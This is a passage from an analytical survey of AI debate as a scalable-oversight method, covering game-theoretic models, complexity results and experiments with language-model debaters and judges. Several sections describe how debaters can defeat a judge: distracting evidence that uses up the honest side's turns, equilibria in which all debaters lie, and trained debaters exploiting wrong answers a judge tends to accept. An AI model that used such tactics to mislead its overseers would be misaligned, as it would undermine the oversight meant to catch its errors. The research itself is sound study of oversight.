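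Checking a selection is easy, because the judge only has to remove the worlds it rules out and recalculate. Finding one can be hard, because 100 facts allow 2¹⁰⁰ selections and each fact changes the significance of the others. For example, fingerprints at the scene of a burglary count against a suspect until another fact shows that she works there.

Wojtowicz concludes that the problem is NP-complete, meaning it is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Grastien (2025), in *Complexity Results of Persuasion*, found a mistake in the proof. Wojtowicz's construction uses a threshold of *p* = 1, which makes the problem easy. A true fact can only remove possibilities, so a sender who has to make the judge certain should show every fact. If all the facts together leave open a world in which *E* is false, no smaller selection can rule it out. Grastien gives a new proof that the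 problem is hard for thresholds below 1.

The result may help explain why people can be persuaded by arguments from public information. The persuader has done the work of finding a selection of facts that the audience could have found but didn't. However, Wojtowicz's receiver doesn't ask what the sender left out, unlike the sceptical buyer in Milgrom's disclosure game. The hardness result also concerns the worst case. Wojtowicz notes that cherry-picking is easy when the facts are separate measurements of the same quantity, because the sender can show the most favourable ones.

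### A coin that nobody uncovers

An interactive proof depends on the judge being able to settle the last step of a dispute, which is impossible with the covered coin that Irving and colleagues describe. Their debaters can discuss things too large to show a person, such as an image with ten billion pixels or the whole internet, by revealing a small region of the image or part of a web page. This works only if the debaters can't fake what they reveal.

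If the covered coin is known to land heads 60 per cent of the time, a Bayesian judge should answer heads and will be right 60 per cent of the time. A witness who saw the coin and has only a slight stake in the answer may help the judge do better, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. Neither kind of evidence can establish soundness, which has to hold however likely a false claim seemed. Many practical questions resemble the covered coin. For example, the evidence on whether a new drug will harm one patient in ten thousand may shift the odds without settling the question.

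### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a model called *feature debate*, in which the only messages are verifiable facts. The judge is Bayesian and can take in only a limited amount of information.

A world is an infinite list of features, *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, each a number between 0 and 1. The answer to the question is the value of some function *f*(*w*), also between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question, 1 means yes and 0 means no. The game has four stages.

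1. Both debaters see the whole world, while the judge knows only the prior.
2. The debaters choose answers *a*₁ and *a*₂ at the same time.
3. They take turns revealing one feature each, in a randomly chosen order, until each has revealed *N*. The judge has the patience for these 2*N* features and no more.
4. The judge calculates *f̂*, the expected value of *f* given the features revealed. Debater 1 receives

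$$|\hat f - a_2| - |\hat f - a_1|$$

and debater 2 receives the opposite. Each debater therefore wants its own answer to be closer to the judge's estimate.

Kovařík and Carey don't let the debaters lie about features. They reason that the opponent could point out a lie, and the judge, who can check one feature per debate, could penalise it.

The debater with the higher answer tries to raise the judge's estimate, and the other tries to lower it. Going second can only help a debater, because the opponent cannot reply. Let *h* be the final estimate under optimal play when the debater with the higher answer goes second, and *l* the final estimate when the debater with the lower answer does. Then *l* is at most *h*. Since the order is random, each debater wants an answer whose average distance from *l* and *h* is as small as possible. The optimal answers are exactly those from *l* to *h*, so the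 largest possible error is the distance from the truth to the farther end of that interval.

The debaters' best answers depend on what the judge will believe after 2*N* features. The truth matters only through its effect on that belief.

### When the truth wins

If *f* depends on at most *N* features, either debater can reveal all of them without the other's help. The judge's estimate then equals the truth, so *l* and *h* do too, and both debaters answer correctly. If *f* depends on *N* + 1 features, no guarantee remains. The error can be as large as 1 in the worst world, and for some questions it averages 1/2.

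Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that cause problems for debate. In an *unfair* question, one side needs much more evidence than the other. Suppose a lottery ticket wins only if all seven of its digits match the draw, and each debater may reveal six digits. If the ticket has won, one debater can reveal six matching digits, but the judge will still put the probability of a win at only 0.1 as long as the other debater doesn't reveal the seventh. Both debaters will therefore answer 0.1, although the right answer is 1.

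A question is *unstable* if any missing feature could reverse its answer. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of payments in a ledger are irregular, and each payment is irregular with probability 1/2. The judge's estimate stays at 1/2 until the judge has seen every payment. If neither debater can reveal every payment alone, both answer 1/2, which is off by 1/2 whether the true answer is 0 or 1.

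The judge can also swing from one extreme to the other. For example, a contract might have a series of amendments, each reversing the one before. If amendments are rare, the judge will assume after each one that no more are coming, and will be almost certain of the current answer. The debater who speaks last can then decide the result, either by revealing another amendment to reverse the answer or by revealing something irrelevant to leave it as it is.

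The third kind involves *distracting evidence*. A debater reveals an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely explanation. For example, one debater shows that a program sends data to an unfamiliar server, and the honest debater has to show that the server belongs to the customer. The judge's overall view is then back where it started, but the honest debater has used a turn. The honest debater can lose more turns if the explanation takes several features. If each distraction needs three replies and each debater has ten turns, four distractions are enough to use all of the honest debater's turns.

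Kovařík and Carey suggest testing for bad debates by measuring how much the debaters' rewards change when they speak in the opposite order. The error can be half the distance between *l* and *h* or more, so a big advantage for the last speaker is a bad sign. But a small advantage doesn't prove that a debate is good. In the question about an odd number of payments, *l* and *h* are both 1/2, so the order makes no difference, but the answer is still wrong.

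### Independent evidence and limited bandwidth

Debate does better when the features are separate pieces of evidence about a yes-or-no question. Kovařík and Carey assume that, once we know the true answer, learning one feature tells us nothing about the others. Questionnaire answers from people who have never met might be an example. Each feature then multiplies the odds of yes to no by a fixed amount, whatever else the judge has seen. On a logarithmic scale, the contributions simply add up:

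$$\log \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = p_0 + E_{\text{yes}} - E_{\text{no}}$$

Here *p*₀ is the prior log-odds, and *E*_yes and *E*_no are the total strengths of the evidence each side reveals. Each debater's best strategy is to show its *N* strongest pieces. The order no longer matters, and there is only one optimal answer.

Suppose the prior odds are even. Five pieces of evidence favour yes, and they multiply the odds by 8, 4, 2, 2 and 2. Two pieces favour no, and each divides the odds by 4. If each side may show only its two strongest pieces, the final odds are (8 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 2 to 1, or a probability of 67 per cent. With all the evidence, the odds would be 256/16 = 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. The debate favours the right answer but gives it too low a probability, because the yes side has three pieces left to show and the no side has none. If the yes side's advantage came entirely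 from many weak pieces, a short debate could favour the wrong answer.

The judge can also estimate how much is missing. If the debaters show their strongest evidence first and one of them has just shown a piece that doubles the odds, each of that debater's remaining pieces can at most double them. The judge can stop as soon as the losing side cannot catch up.

In a second special case, each argument conveys only one binary digit of a feature, starting with the most significant. This is like learning which city someone lives in before learning the street. Kovařík and Carey assume that later features matter less and less:

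$$|f(w) - f(w')| \le L \sum_i 2^{-i}\,|w_i - w'_i|$$

A debater who wants an accurate result can reveal many digits of the first few features and fewer of the later ones. In 55 turns, it can reveal ten digits of the first feature, nine of the second, and so on down to one digit of the tenth. The judge's estimate is then within about 0.006*L* of the truth, whatever the opponent reveals. In general, the error falls to about *L*/2^√*N* after *N* rounds. This is much better than the result for arbitrary questions, since *f* may depend on infinitely many features. The improved result relies on everyone knowing in advance which features matter most.

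### The ledger as a disclosure game

The ledger of 1,024 payments shows how much a debate depends on what the debaters may say. Suppose only the debaters can see the ledger, and each may show the judge two payments. Alice, who argues that 768 payments are irregular, shows two irregular ones. Bob, who argues that only 256 are irregular, shows two regular ones.

Feature debate's judge updates on the values and ignores the reasons why the debaters chose them. After seeing only Alice's two payments, this judge would give her total a probability of about 90 per cent, whichever total was right. After seeing Bob's as well, the judge calculates

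$$P(e \mid 768) = \frac{768 \times 767 \times 256 \times 255}{1024 \times 1023 \times 1022 \times 1021} = P(e \mid 256)$$

so the posterior returns to 1/2. Bob's reply has protected the judge from being misled but hasn't shown which total is right.

A judge who considers how the debaters chose their examples reaches the same result. Both debaters can always find two suitable payments. If they choose at random among the suitable payments, the judge is equally likely to see any given set of examples under either total. Allowing more examples leaves the judge's posterior at exactly 1/2 until one side can show the 257 that prove its case.

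The judge can do better by deciding which payments count. Suppose the judge picks three payments at random and announces that the majority of them will decide the verdict. Whichever side has the majority can prove it by showing two payments, and the verdict is right about 84 per cent of the time. But this is random sampling with the debaters' help, so it still fails when the totals are as close as 768 and 767. To prove by disclosure alone that 768 was right, Alice would have to show all 768 irregular payments.

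The halving protocol needs only one payment in either case, because the debaters may make claims about payments they don't show. When Alice says the first half of the ledger contains 384 irregular payments, she is describing 512 payments, of which the judge will see at most one. She couldn't make this claim in a disclosure game, and the judge would have no reason to believe it in a cheap-talk game. In the halving protocol, she has to defend it until the dispute narrows to a single payment, which the judge can look up.

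Kovařík and Carey consider the lack of such claims an important limitation of feature debate. They imagine a dispute about whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, in which the judge can inspect only one pixel. One debater says that a brown patch is the dog's ear, and the other says that it is a collar on a white cat. Each claim commits the debater who makes it to further claims, until the two disagree about the colour of a single pixel. Kovařík and Carey suggest modelling these commitments with a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probabilities of different claims depend on one another, but warn that such networks require a lot of computation and are hard to obtain.

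How much a single ledger entry proves therefore depends on how the judge came to see it. Suppose the judge learns that payment 1 is regular. If the judge picked it at random, the probability that the total is 256 rises from 1/2 to 3/4. If Bob picked it as an example, the probability stays at 1/2. But if a halving debate has forced Alice to say that payment 1 is irregular, the entry disproves her claim that the total is 768, because she could have told the truth throughout if that total were right.

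## What each formalism assumes about the judge

A Bayesian judge in a disclosure game has to work out why Bob chose to show payment 1, while the judge in a halving debate about the ledger doesn't have to ask why Bob led the dispute there.

| | Judge in an interactive proof | Bayesian judge |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge beforehand | The question and the rules | The rules, the debaters' aims and the probability of every possible state |
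| Computing power | Polynomial time | Unlimited |
| Debaters' motives | Ignores them | Uses them to interpret every message |
| Verdict rule | Follows a published procedure | In most models, gives whichever verdict looks best after the debate |

The judge in an interactive proof needs no prior, because the guarantee covers every ledger, however unlikely. Prover-estimator debate is a partial exception, because its guarantee holds only on average over a distribution of questions. Only the designer of the rules has to consider motives, and must assume that Bob wants to win and can find Alice's mistake.

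A Bayesian judge needs a correct theory of how the debaters choose their messages, because too much scepticism can mislead a judge as badly as too little. In the software example, Alice has no test log half the time. If the judge wrongly believes that she always has one, the judge will take her silence to mean that the program passed only one test. But Alice is usually silent because she has no log, and the programs she is silent about pass 2.2 tests on average.

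A judge who thinks about each case afresh can find it hard to commit to a rule. Under Li and colleagues' rules, for example, Alice can lose by truthfully saying that only 50 of 99 papers support her claim. A judge who believes she is honest may want to forgive her. But if debaters expected forgiveness, liars would make equally fragile arguments.

### Rules for a listener with little time

In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) ask which rules give an uninformed listener the best chance of reaching the right conclusion. In their model, a question has five aspects, each of which independently favours Alice or Bob with equal probability, and whoever has at least three should win. Both debaters know which side each aspect favours. They can prove that an aspect favours them but can't lie, and the listener has time for only two such proofs. There are 2⁵ = 32 equally likely states,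 so we can compare rules by counting the states in which the wrong side wins.

First, suppose only Alice speaks. If she could win by proving any two aspects, she would win wrongly in all 10 states where exactly two favour her. A better rule divides the aspects into two groups, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and requires the two aspects she proves to come from the same group. If three aspects favour her, at least two must be in one group, so she never loses wrongly. She wins wrongly only when exactly two aspects favour her and they share a group, which happens in 4 states. No rule with one speaker does better.

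If Alice and Bob each prove one aspect at the same time, the best rule gives 5 wrong verdicts on average. If Bob speaks after hearing Alice, the minimum falls to 3. Glazer and Rubinstein achieve it with this rule:

| What Alice proves | Replies that win for Bob |
|---|---|
| Aspect 1 | Aspect 2 only |
| Aspect 2 | Aspect 3 or aspect 5 |
| Aspect 3 | Aspect 4 only |
| Aspect 4 | Aspect 2 or aspect 5 |
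| Aspect 5 | Aspect 1 or aspect 4 |

If aspects 1 and 2 both favour Alice, she can prove aspect 1 and Bob has no valid reply. She therefore wins even when only those two aspects favour her and she should lose. The same error occurs when only aspects 3 and 4 favour her. When only aspects 1, 3 and 5 favour her, she loses but should win.

The five aspects carry equal weight, yet under this rule the strength of a reply depends on what it answers. Neither aspect 1 nor aspect 3 answers the other. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule contains such a pair. They think this may explain why people in ordinary arguments tend to answer an example with a similar one. They asked 38 students to imagine a debate about education in the world's capitals, in which an opponent had shown that standards had fallen in Bangkok. The students could reply with evidence of improvement in Manila, Mexico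 City, Cairo or Brussels, and half chose Manila. When the opponent's example was Amsterdam, 78 per cent of another 62 students chose Brussels. A reply about a distant city may sound like an admission that standards fell in the nearby ones. These were small classroom surveys, and Glazer and Rubinstein call for more experiments.

So far, the listener has followed the rule. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, Glazer and Rubinstein ask whether a listener who could choose freely would still follow it. In at least one equilibrium, the listener would. For example, if Alice proves aspect 1 and Bob proves aspect 2, the probability that Alice deserves to win is only 1/5, so it makes sense to rule for Bob.

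But the same game has a worse equilibrium that seems at least as natural. Alice proves the first aspect that favours her, Bob proves the next one that favours him, and the listener assumes that any aspect they skipped favours the other side. Alice then wins whenever aspect 1 favours her, and the number of wrong verdicts rises to 7. In this example, commitment helps because the listener can show the debaters which equilibrium to play by announcing a rule, and following that rule doesn't require the listener to do anything unreasonable.

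The best rules may also be hard to put into words. Suppose the five aspects concern three men and two women, and the debaters can refer to people only as "a man" or "a woman". The best rule with a reply then gives 7 wrong verdicts. A rule that lets only Alice speak and requires her to cite two men or two women still gives 4, so the listener does better without Bob. AI debate also relies on instructions in ordinary language, and a second debater may add less when those instructions are crude.

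Glazer and Rubinstein mention a debate in which the listener makes no mistakes. Alice lists three aspects that she says favour her, and Bob wins if he can prove that one of them doesn't. The listener checks at most one proof and needs no prior. As in the halving debate, Alice makes unproved claims that Bob can attack. The minimum of three wrong verdicts therefore comes from a ban on unproved claims, combined with the listener's lack of time.

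### Rewarding the side with more evidence

Heckett and Conitzer study commitment in a more general model. The judge announces a *policy*, which gives each debater's probability of winning for every pair of moves the two might make. The true scenario limits which moves each debater can make. In the versions considered here, a policy's *error* is the probability that the wrong debater wins, averaged over the judge's prior.

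Some of the best policies decide the verdict partly at random. In one of Heckett and Conitzer's examples, a randomized policy has an error of 5 per cent, while every deterministic policy has an error of at least 5.6 per cent.

Given a full list of scenarios and moves, a computer can calculate a policy's error in polynomial time, but deciding whether some policy has zero error is NP-complete. The proof turns a logical formula into a debate. The formula has true-or-false variables, and clauses that each list several conditions, at least one of which must hold.

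1. For each variable, there is a scenario in which Alice should win. Her possible moves are to call that variable true or to call it false.
2. For each clause, there is a scenario in which Bob should win. He names a variable from the clause, and Alice can reply only with values that would break the clause's conditions.
3. A policy that is right in every scenario has to favour a value for each variable, and those values have to satisfy every clause.

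A fast method for checking whether a perfect policy exists would therefore give a fast method for checking whether such a formula has a solution. With commitment, the judge avoids difficult reasoning during the debate, but the designer may have to solve an even harder problem beforehand.

It's much easier to find a good policy, as opposed to a perfect one, when the side that should win has many more moves available. The judge can put all possible moves by both debaters in a random order, publish it, and rule for whoever makes the higher-ranked move. Each debater simply plays its highest-ranked available move. If the right side has *w* moves and the wrong side has *l*, the highest-ranked of them all belongs to the wrong side with probability

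$$\frac{l}{w+l}$$

In the minimum-wage example, one economist has 32 supporting cases and the other has 8. If each submitted a single case, the wrong side would win 8/40 = 20 per cent of the time. But each has to submit four, and the ranking applies to whole sets of four. The number of possible sets is

$$\binom{32}{4} = 35{,}960 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \binom{8}{4} = 70$$

The error falls to 70/36,030, or about 0.2 per cent, because choosing sets of four turns an advantage of 4 to 1 into one of about 514 to 1.

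If each economist also knows which cases the other has, the judge can do better. The judge marks about 0.45 per cent of each economist's possible sets at random. A marked set beats an unmarked one, and the judge tosses a coin in advance to decide which set wins in every pair of marked sets. On average, the right side has about 160 marked sets, while the wrong side usually has none. Even if the wrong side has one or two, the right side can almost certainly find a marked set that beats them all. Heckett and Conitzer show that a policy of this kind has an error of at most 0.0035 per cent.

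In general, when debaters know each other's options, the achievable error falls faster than any power of *w*/*l*. When they don't, in some games every policy has an error of at least *l*/2*w*. Two copies of the same AI model probably know much the same evidence, so the more favourable result may be the relevant one for AI debate. However, the full table of verdicts in the minimum-wage example has about 65 million rows and as many columns. A formula that gives each set a random-looking number could replace the table, but the debaters would then have to search through their sets to find the best one.

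### The ranking rule applied to the ledger

Suppose Alice and Bob may each show the judge one payment from the ledger. Alice, who argues for 768, shows an irregular payment, and Bob shows a regular one. Whichever total is right, the side defending it has 768 payments to choose from and the other side has 256. Under the ranking rule, the right side therefore wins 768/1,024 = 75 per cent of the time. Drawing one payment at random would be just as accurate, because the highest-ranked payment is in effect a random one, and the debater it supports will show it.

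If the judge ranks pairs of payments and each side shows two, the correct side has 294,528 possible pairs and the other has 32,640, so the correct side wins 90 per cent of the time. With four payments a side, it wins about 99 per cent of the time. But the rule only favours the side with more examples. If the disputed totals were 768 and 767, Alice would win about three quarters of the time whichever side was right, and the judge would do no better than chance.

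The ranking rule needs no prior if the judge draws the ranking after the ledger is complete. With one payment a side, it is right 75 per cent of the time for either total. Now consider a Bayesian judge who starts out 90 per cent sure that the total is 768. If Bob's payment ranks higher, the odds in favour of 768 fall from 9 to 1 to

$$\frac{9}{1} \times \frac{1}{3} = \frac{3}{1}$$

This judge still rules for Alice whatever the ranking shows. If the prior is correct, the judge is right 90 per cent of the time, but always wrong when the total is 256. This may be the better policy for a single decision, but it is a bad one for training because no debater would ever gain by answering 256.

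### Judges who ignore how debaters select evidence

*Selection neglect* is treating evidence as if nobody had selected it. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) uses the term "naive belief" for what a judge would believe if they assumed the sender had disclosed every experimental result. The judge in feature debate updates in a similarly naive way.

Good rules can protect a naive judge. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) considers two advocates who each have a large collection of studies. In each collection, a fifth of the studies estimate some quantity at 9 and the rest at 4. Alice wants a high estimate, Bob wants a low one, and the judge averages what they publish. If Alice fills her half of the space with 9s and Bob fills his with 4s, the judge arrives at 6.5, although the average across all the studies is 5.

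Suppose instead that each study has its own space, which stays empty if the owner withholds the study. Alice then fills a fifth of her spaces and Bob fills four fifths of his. The judge sees four times as many 4s as 9s, and their average is

$$\frac{1 \times 9 + 4 \times 4}{5} = 5$$

The judge gets the right answer without thinking about the advocates' motives, because the empty spaces reduce the influence of the side with less favourable evidence. Cao and Sun prove that if the advocates know each other's studies, every Nash equilibrium of this game gives the same estimate.

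AI debate usually gives both sides the same number of turns and lets them use those turns for their strongest points, so it resembles the version that produced 6.5. Cao and Sun's solution would be hard to copy because it requires listing all the studies in advance, and nobody can list every argument a debater might make.

### Odd and even numbers of debaters

*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) assumes a judge with selection neglect and *n* debaters who all know the right answer. The debaters state their answers in turn, each having heard the earlier ones. If they all agree, the judge accepts their answer. Otherwise, they present evidence for *T* rounds, and the judge picks the answer with the highest score.

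Each answer's score starts at the logarithm of the judge's prior. Each piece of evidence adds 1 to the score of a false answer and 1 + λ to the score of the true one. A positive λ means the truth is easier to support. The judge then picks at random one of the debaters who gave the winning answer. That debater receives 1, and every debater also receives ε if the judge is right. A negative ε means the debaters slightly prefer the judge to be wrong.

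If λ is positive and ε is negative, two debaters will both tell the truth. If Alice opened with the false answer, Bob could give the true one, win the exchange of evidence and take all the credit, so Alice starts with the truth. Bob would lose if he contradicted her, so he agrees and has an even chance of the credit.

With three debaters, all of them lie. Two debaters produce more evidence than one, so the majority wins even though true evidence has a small advantage. Each debater therefore wants to be in the majority, and they all choose the false answer because they slightly prefer the judge to be wrong.

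Sornwanee proves that this pattern holds for any number of debaters. If λ is negative and ε is positive, the results swap, and debaters tell the truth when their number is odd and lie when it is even. Debaters can split evenly only when their number is even, and the strength of true evidence then decides the result. With an odd number, their own preference decides it.

The theorems require two possible answers, small values of λ and ε, and enough rounds to outweigh the judge's prior. For example, if the judge starts with odds of 9 to 1 against the truth and λ is 0.1, the debaters need about 22 rounds (ln 9 / 0.1).

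The effect of odd and even numbers of debaters holds only if every debater foresees all the later moves and their evidence is almost equally strong. If λ were above 1, one honest debater could outweigh two liars, and the effect would disappear for three debaters. The result for two debaters is more useful because it depends only on whether λ is positive. That condition closely resembles Irving and colleagues' central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the judge has a misconception that makes the truth harder to support, both debaters lie, even if they slightly prefer the judge to be right.

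### Random and systematic human error

In a proof system, asking more people can correct for random human errors. In the version of doubly-efficient debate that *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies, the judge settles a disputed step with repeated, independent queries. If each person is right 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the majority of 25 people is right about 98 per cent of the time. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) argues that random errors should also average out over training when the verdicts serve as a reward.

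Taking a majority vote doesn't remove systematic errors. If 70 per cent of people give the wrong answer to a particular question, the majority of 25 people will be wrong about 98 per cent of the time. The proofs about debate don't rule this out, because they define the correct verdict as the oracle's answer. A protocol can therefore satisfy completeness and soundness and still reproduce a common misconception. For this reason, the safety case also assumes that the systematic error in human judgements is limited and that the model trained to imitate those judgements adds only a limited amount of its own.

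*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from UK AISI, tries to build such a limit into the rules. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. (This ε is unrelated to Sornwanee's.) Bob may replace the human answers with his own on any set of questions up to this fraction. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives any such replacement.

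If ε is 0.1 per cent, Bob can change any one of the ledger's 1,024 entries, since one entry is just under 0.1 per cent of the total. Alice can then no longer defend the claim that exactly 768 payments are irregular, even if it's true, but she can still defend the claim that most are. Like the sensitivity limit in Li and colleagues' protocol, this rule protects the judge by excluding conclusions that a few errors could reverse.

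The post also identifies a problem with measuring ε. A low error rate on ordinary questions guarantees little, because trained debaters may lead the judge to very unusual ones. Even if people are wrong about only one in a thousand of the questions they normally meet, most of the questions in a debate could fall within that thousandth. Developers can see which questions trained debaters put to the judge, but they still need another way to find out how often people get those questions wrong.

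Using several judges is a possible remedy. Voudouris argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that juries help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but can make things worse when jurors share a bias. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested groups of judges on scientific topics, where about half the judges started out with a mistaken general belief. When people voted after a debate and their votes were weighted, accuracy rose from 46 to 65 per cent, a gain only slightly larger than the 16 points for people judging alone. For language models, no method of combining judges significantly improved group accuracy, even with more judges. The models may share many of their errors, but the experiment doesn't establish that this is the reason.

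Bayesian models can describe some biases more directly. A prejudice is a mistaken prior, which enough evidence can outweigh. Selection neglect is a mistaken assumption about how debaters choose what to show, and rules such as Cao and Sun's can compensate for it. A designer can even use a judge with a known tendency to err. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, wrongly accepted answers make up at least 70 per cent of the judges' errors in 14 of 20 settings. If a judge accepts 95 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones, and half of all answers are right, then by Bayes' rule an accepted answer is right with probability 0.475/0.575, or about 83 per cent.

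Like the complexity theorist's ε, this Bayesian correction is unreliable if it uses error rates that developers measured before the debaters learned to exploit the judge. If training teaches the debaters which wrong answers the judge tends to accept, the share of wrong answers that pass might rise from 20 to 80 per cent. An accepted answer would then be right only about 54 per cent of the time, while a designer relying on the old figures would still expect 83 per cent.

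## Equilibrium play and what training reaches

Every result so far assumes that the debaters play well, but the definition of good play varies. Some definitions require much more of a debater than others, and under some, debaters can play well and still produce a useless debate.

### Four definitions of good play

In a zero-sum game, each player has a safe strategy, the one with the best guaranteed result. Suppose Alice's safe strategy guarantees that she wins at least 60 per cent of debates. Von Neumann proved that if the game is finite and the players may randomise, Bob has a strategy that holds her to 60 per cent. That figure is the game's *value*. The game may have many equilibria, but Alice wins equally often in all of them, because otherwise one player would gain by switching to their safe strategy. Irving and colleagues' original argument and Kovařík and Carey's feature debate both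 rely on this idea.

A dominant strategy, such as honesty in Li and colleagues' protocol, is easier for a debater to follow because it doesn't require considering the opponent. Li and colleagues write that training for dominant strategies is much more stable and tractable in practice than training for Stackelberg equilibria, though they report no training runs. Training can still be difficult because a dominant strategy only has to do at least as well as the alternatives. If Bob hasn't yet learned to spot mistakes, Alice wins whether she lies or not, so her reward gives her no incentive to be honest.

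Prover-estimator debate uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice fixes her strategy and Bob replies to it. In an ordinary zero-sum game the order makes no difference, because a player can reveal a safe strategy without losing anything. The order matters here because Bob has limited computing power. The proof constructs a strategy for him that is tailored to Alice's, so he may need a new one whenever she changes hers.

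Economists usually analyse cheap talk and disclosure with *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*. In this equilibrium, every player, including the judge, makes the best choice at each point given its beliefs, and those beliefs follow from the other players' strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

| Definition | What a debater must know about the others | Can bad equilibria exist beside good ones? |
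|---|---|---|
| Value of a zero-sum game | The judge's rule, but not the opponent's strategy | No, each side wins equally often in all of them |
| Dominant strategy | The judge's rule only | Not with a wrong verdict, because the debater who is right would switch to honesty and win |
| Stackelberg equilibrium | Bob must know Alice's strategy, and Alice must foresee his best reply | Alice's average reward is the same in all of them, but she may err on some questions |
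| Perfect Bayesian equilibrium | How the judge will interpret every message | Yes, including babbling |

The last row differs from the others because the judge is a player. If the judge follows a published rule, only the debaters make choices, and one's win is the other's loss. Suppose both debaters know the total in the ledger. Let *a* be Alice's chance of winning when it is 768, as she claims, and *b* her chance when it is 256. Each of these is the value of a zero-sum game. If the two totals are equally likely, the judge is therefore right with probability

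$$\tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)$$

in every equilibrium. A bad rule may make *a* equal to *b*, in which case the judge does no better than a coin toss. But a good rule has no bad equilibrium for the debaters to fall into.

If the judge publishes no rule and gives whichever verdict looks best, more than one equilibrium is possible. In one, the debaters carry out the halving debate properly and the judge is always right. In another, they write down arbitrary numbers, and the judge ignores them, looks up a payment at random and is right 75 per cent of the time. Neither debater gains by arguing properly, since the judge pays no attention, and the judge has no reason to pay attention to arbitrary numbers. A published rule removes the second equilibrium only if the judge keeps to it, and developers who retrain a judge model as the debaters improve are changing the rule during the game.

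Commitment by the debaters can also remove bad equilibria. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, show that with only two possible states, their condition for full revelation holds as long as at least one sender cares at all what information is revealed.

### Can competition guarantee anything?

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) applies the cheap-talk model to debates between language models. Each question has a right answer *Y*, either 0 or 1. Two debaters argue for opposite answers, and each tries to maximise the probability that the judge chooses its own. Before the debate, the judge sees *X*₀, which consists of both debaters' initial answers and reasons. Let *R*₀ be the lowest error rate that a judge can achieve from *X*₀ alone.

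The judge chooses a rule *J* for turning *X*₀ and the debate messages *M* into a verdict. The debaters then play an equilibrium *e* of the resulting game, and Chen, Niu and colleagues assume it is the one that is worst for the judge. They conclude that

$$\min_J \max_e P\big(J(X_0, M_e) \neq Y\big) = R_0$$

In other words, competition by itself guarantees the judge nothing beyond what the initial answers already reveal.

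It is simple to prove that the error rate need not be higher than *R*₀, because the judge can always ignore the debate. To show that it can't be lower, Chen, Niu and colleagues state, without deriving it, that optimal play makes the messages independent of the right answer. This doesn't hold for every debate. It requires that both debaters can send the same messages whichever answer is true, and that the judge can't check them. The debaters can then play the same way in both cases, as in the cheap-talk version of the ledger dispute.

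Under these conditions, if at least one debater knows the right answer, the verdict is unrelated to the truth in every equilibrium, not only in the worst one. Suppose Alice knows the answer and the value of the game is 60 per cent. She can win at least 60 per cent of the time in each case, while Bob can hold her to 60 per cent on average, so she must win exactly 60 per cent of the time in both cases.

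A useful equilibrium can exist if neither debater knows the answer. Suppose the question is whether the ledger contains an odd number of irregular payments. Alice, who argues for "odd", has seen only the first half, and Bob has seen only the second. Each half is equally likely to contain an odd or an even number of them. The judge asks both for a report and rules for "odd" if exactly one of them reports an odd number. If Bob reports truthfully, Alice wins half the time whatever she says, and the same holds for Bob if Alice reports truthfully. Truthful reports are an equilibrium, so the judge can always be right. But random reports are also an equilibrium, and the debaters earn no more from truthful reports than from random ones.

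The proposition no longer applies when the truth affects what a debater can say or what happens after it speaks. In the halving debate, for example, the judge looks up a payment. A judge with quotation-checking software can reject an invented quotation, and a judge who can follow a calculation can reject an incorrect one. Chen, Niu and colleagues suggest that in experiments where competitive debate helped the judge, the debaters reached an informative equilibrium. But in their model, no such equilibrium exists if a debater knows the answer. More likely, the judge could check something, or the debater defending the truth had better arguments.

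### Collaborative debate

Chen, Niu and colleagues propose giving both debaters the same goal, which is to tell the judge as much as possible about the right answer. Debater *i*'s utility is the information that its message *m*ᵢ adds to the initial answers and the earlier messages:

$$I(Y; m_i \mid X_0, M^{(t-1)})$$

They conclude that collaborative debate does at least as well as competitive debate, and strictly better whenever the messages carry information. The comparison is uneven because it uses the worst equilibrium for competitive debate and the best one for collaborative debate. The claim about information is also too strong. In the courtroom example, the prosecutor's investigation tells the judge something about guilt, but the judge is right 70 per cent of the time with or without the investigation. In training, developers would also need to know the right answers to reward debaters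 for revealing them, and debate is meant for questions where developers don't know the answers.

The experiments used prompts instead of rewards. In most of them, language models had to decide whether a response by GPT-4 contained a mistake. The tasks came from ReaLMistake, a benchmark that covers writing math problems, verifying facts and deciding whether questions are answerable. Chen, Niu and colleagues compared three kinds of debate:

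- Competitive debaters defended opposite verdicts assigned to them.
- Consensus-seeking debaters revised their answers towards agreement.
- Collaborative debaters received instructions to add what the other had missed, support claims with quotations, concede correct points and state their confidence.

They scored each method by its *precision* *P*, the share of flagged responses that really contain a mistake, and its *recall* *R*, the share of mistaken responses that it flags. The main score gives recall more weight:

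$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

These are the average scores out of 100 over ten runs. The model named first in each pair also served as judge.

| Models | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
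| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Competitive debate did much worse than a single model in all four pairings. Collaborative debate beat the better model by two or three points in three pairings and did worse than it in the fourth. Perfect cooperation, with the judge always siding with whichever model was right, could have achieved far more, cutting the better model's errors by 18 to 77 per cent, depending on the pair and the task.

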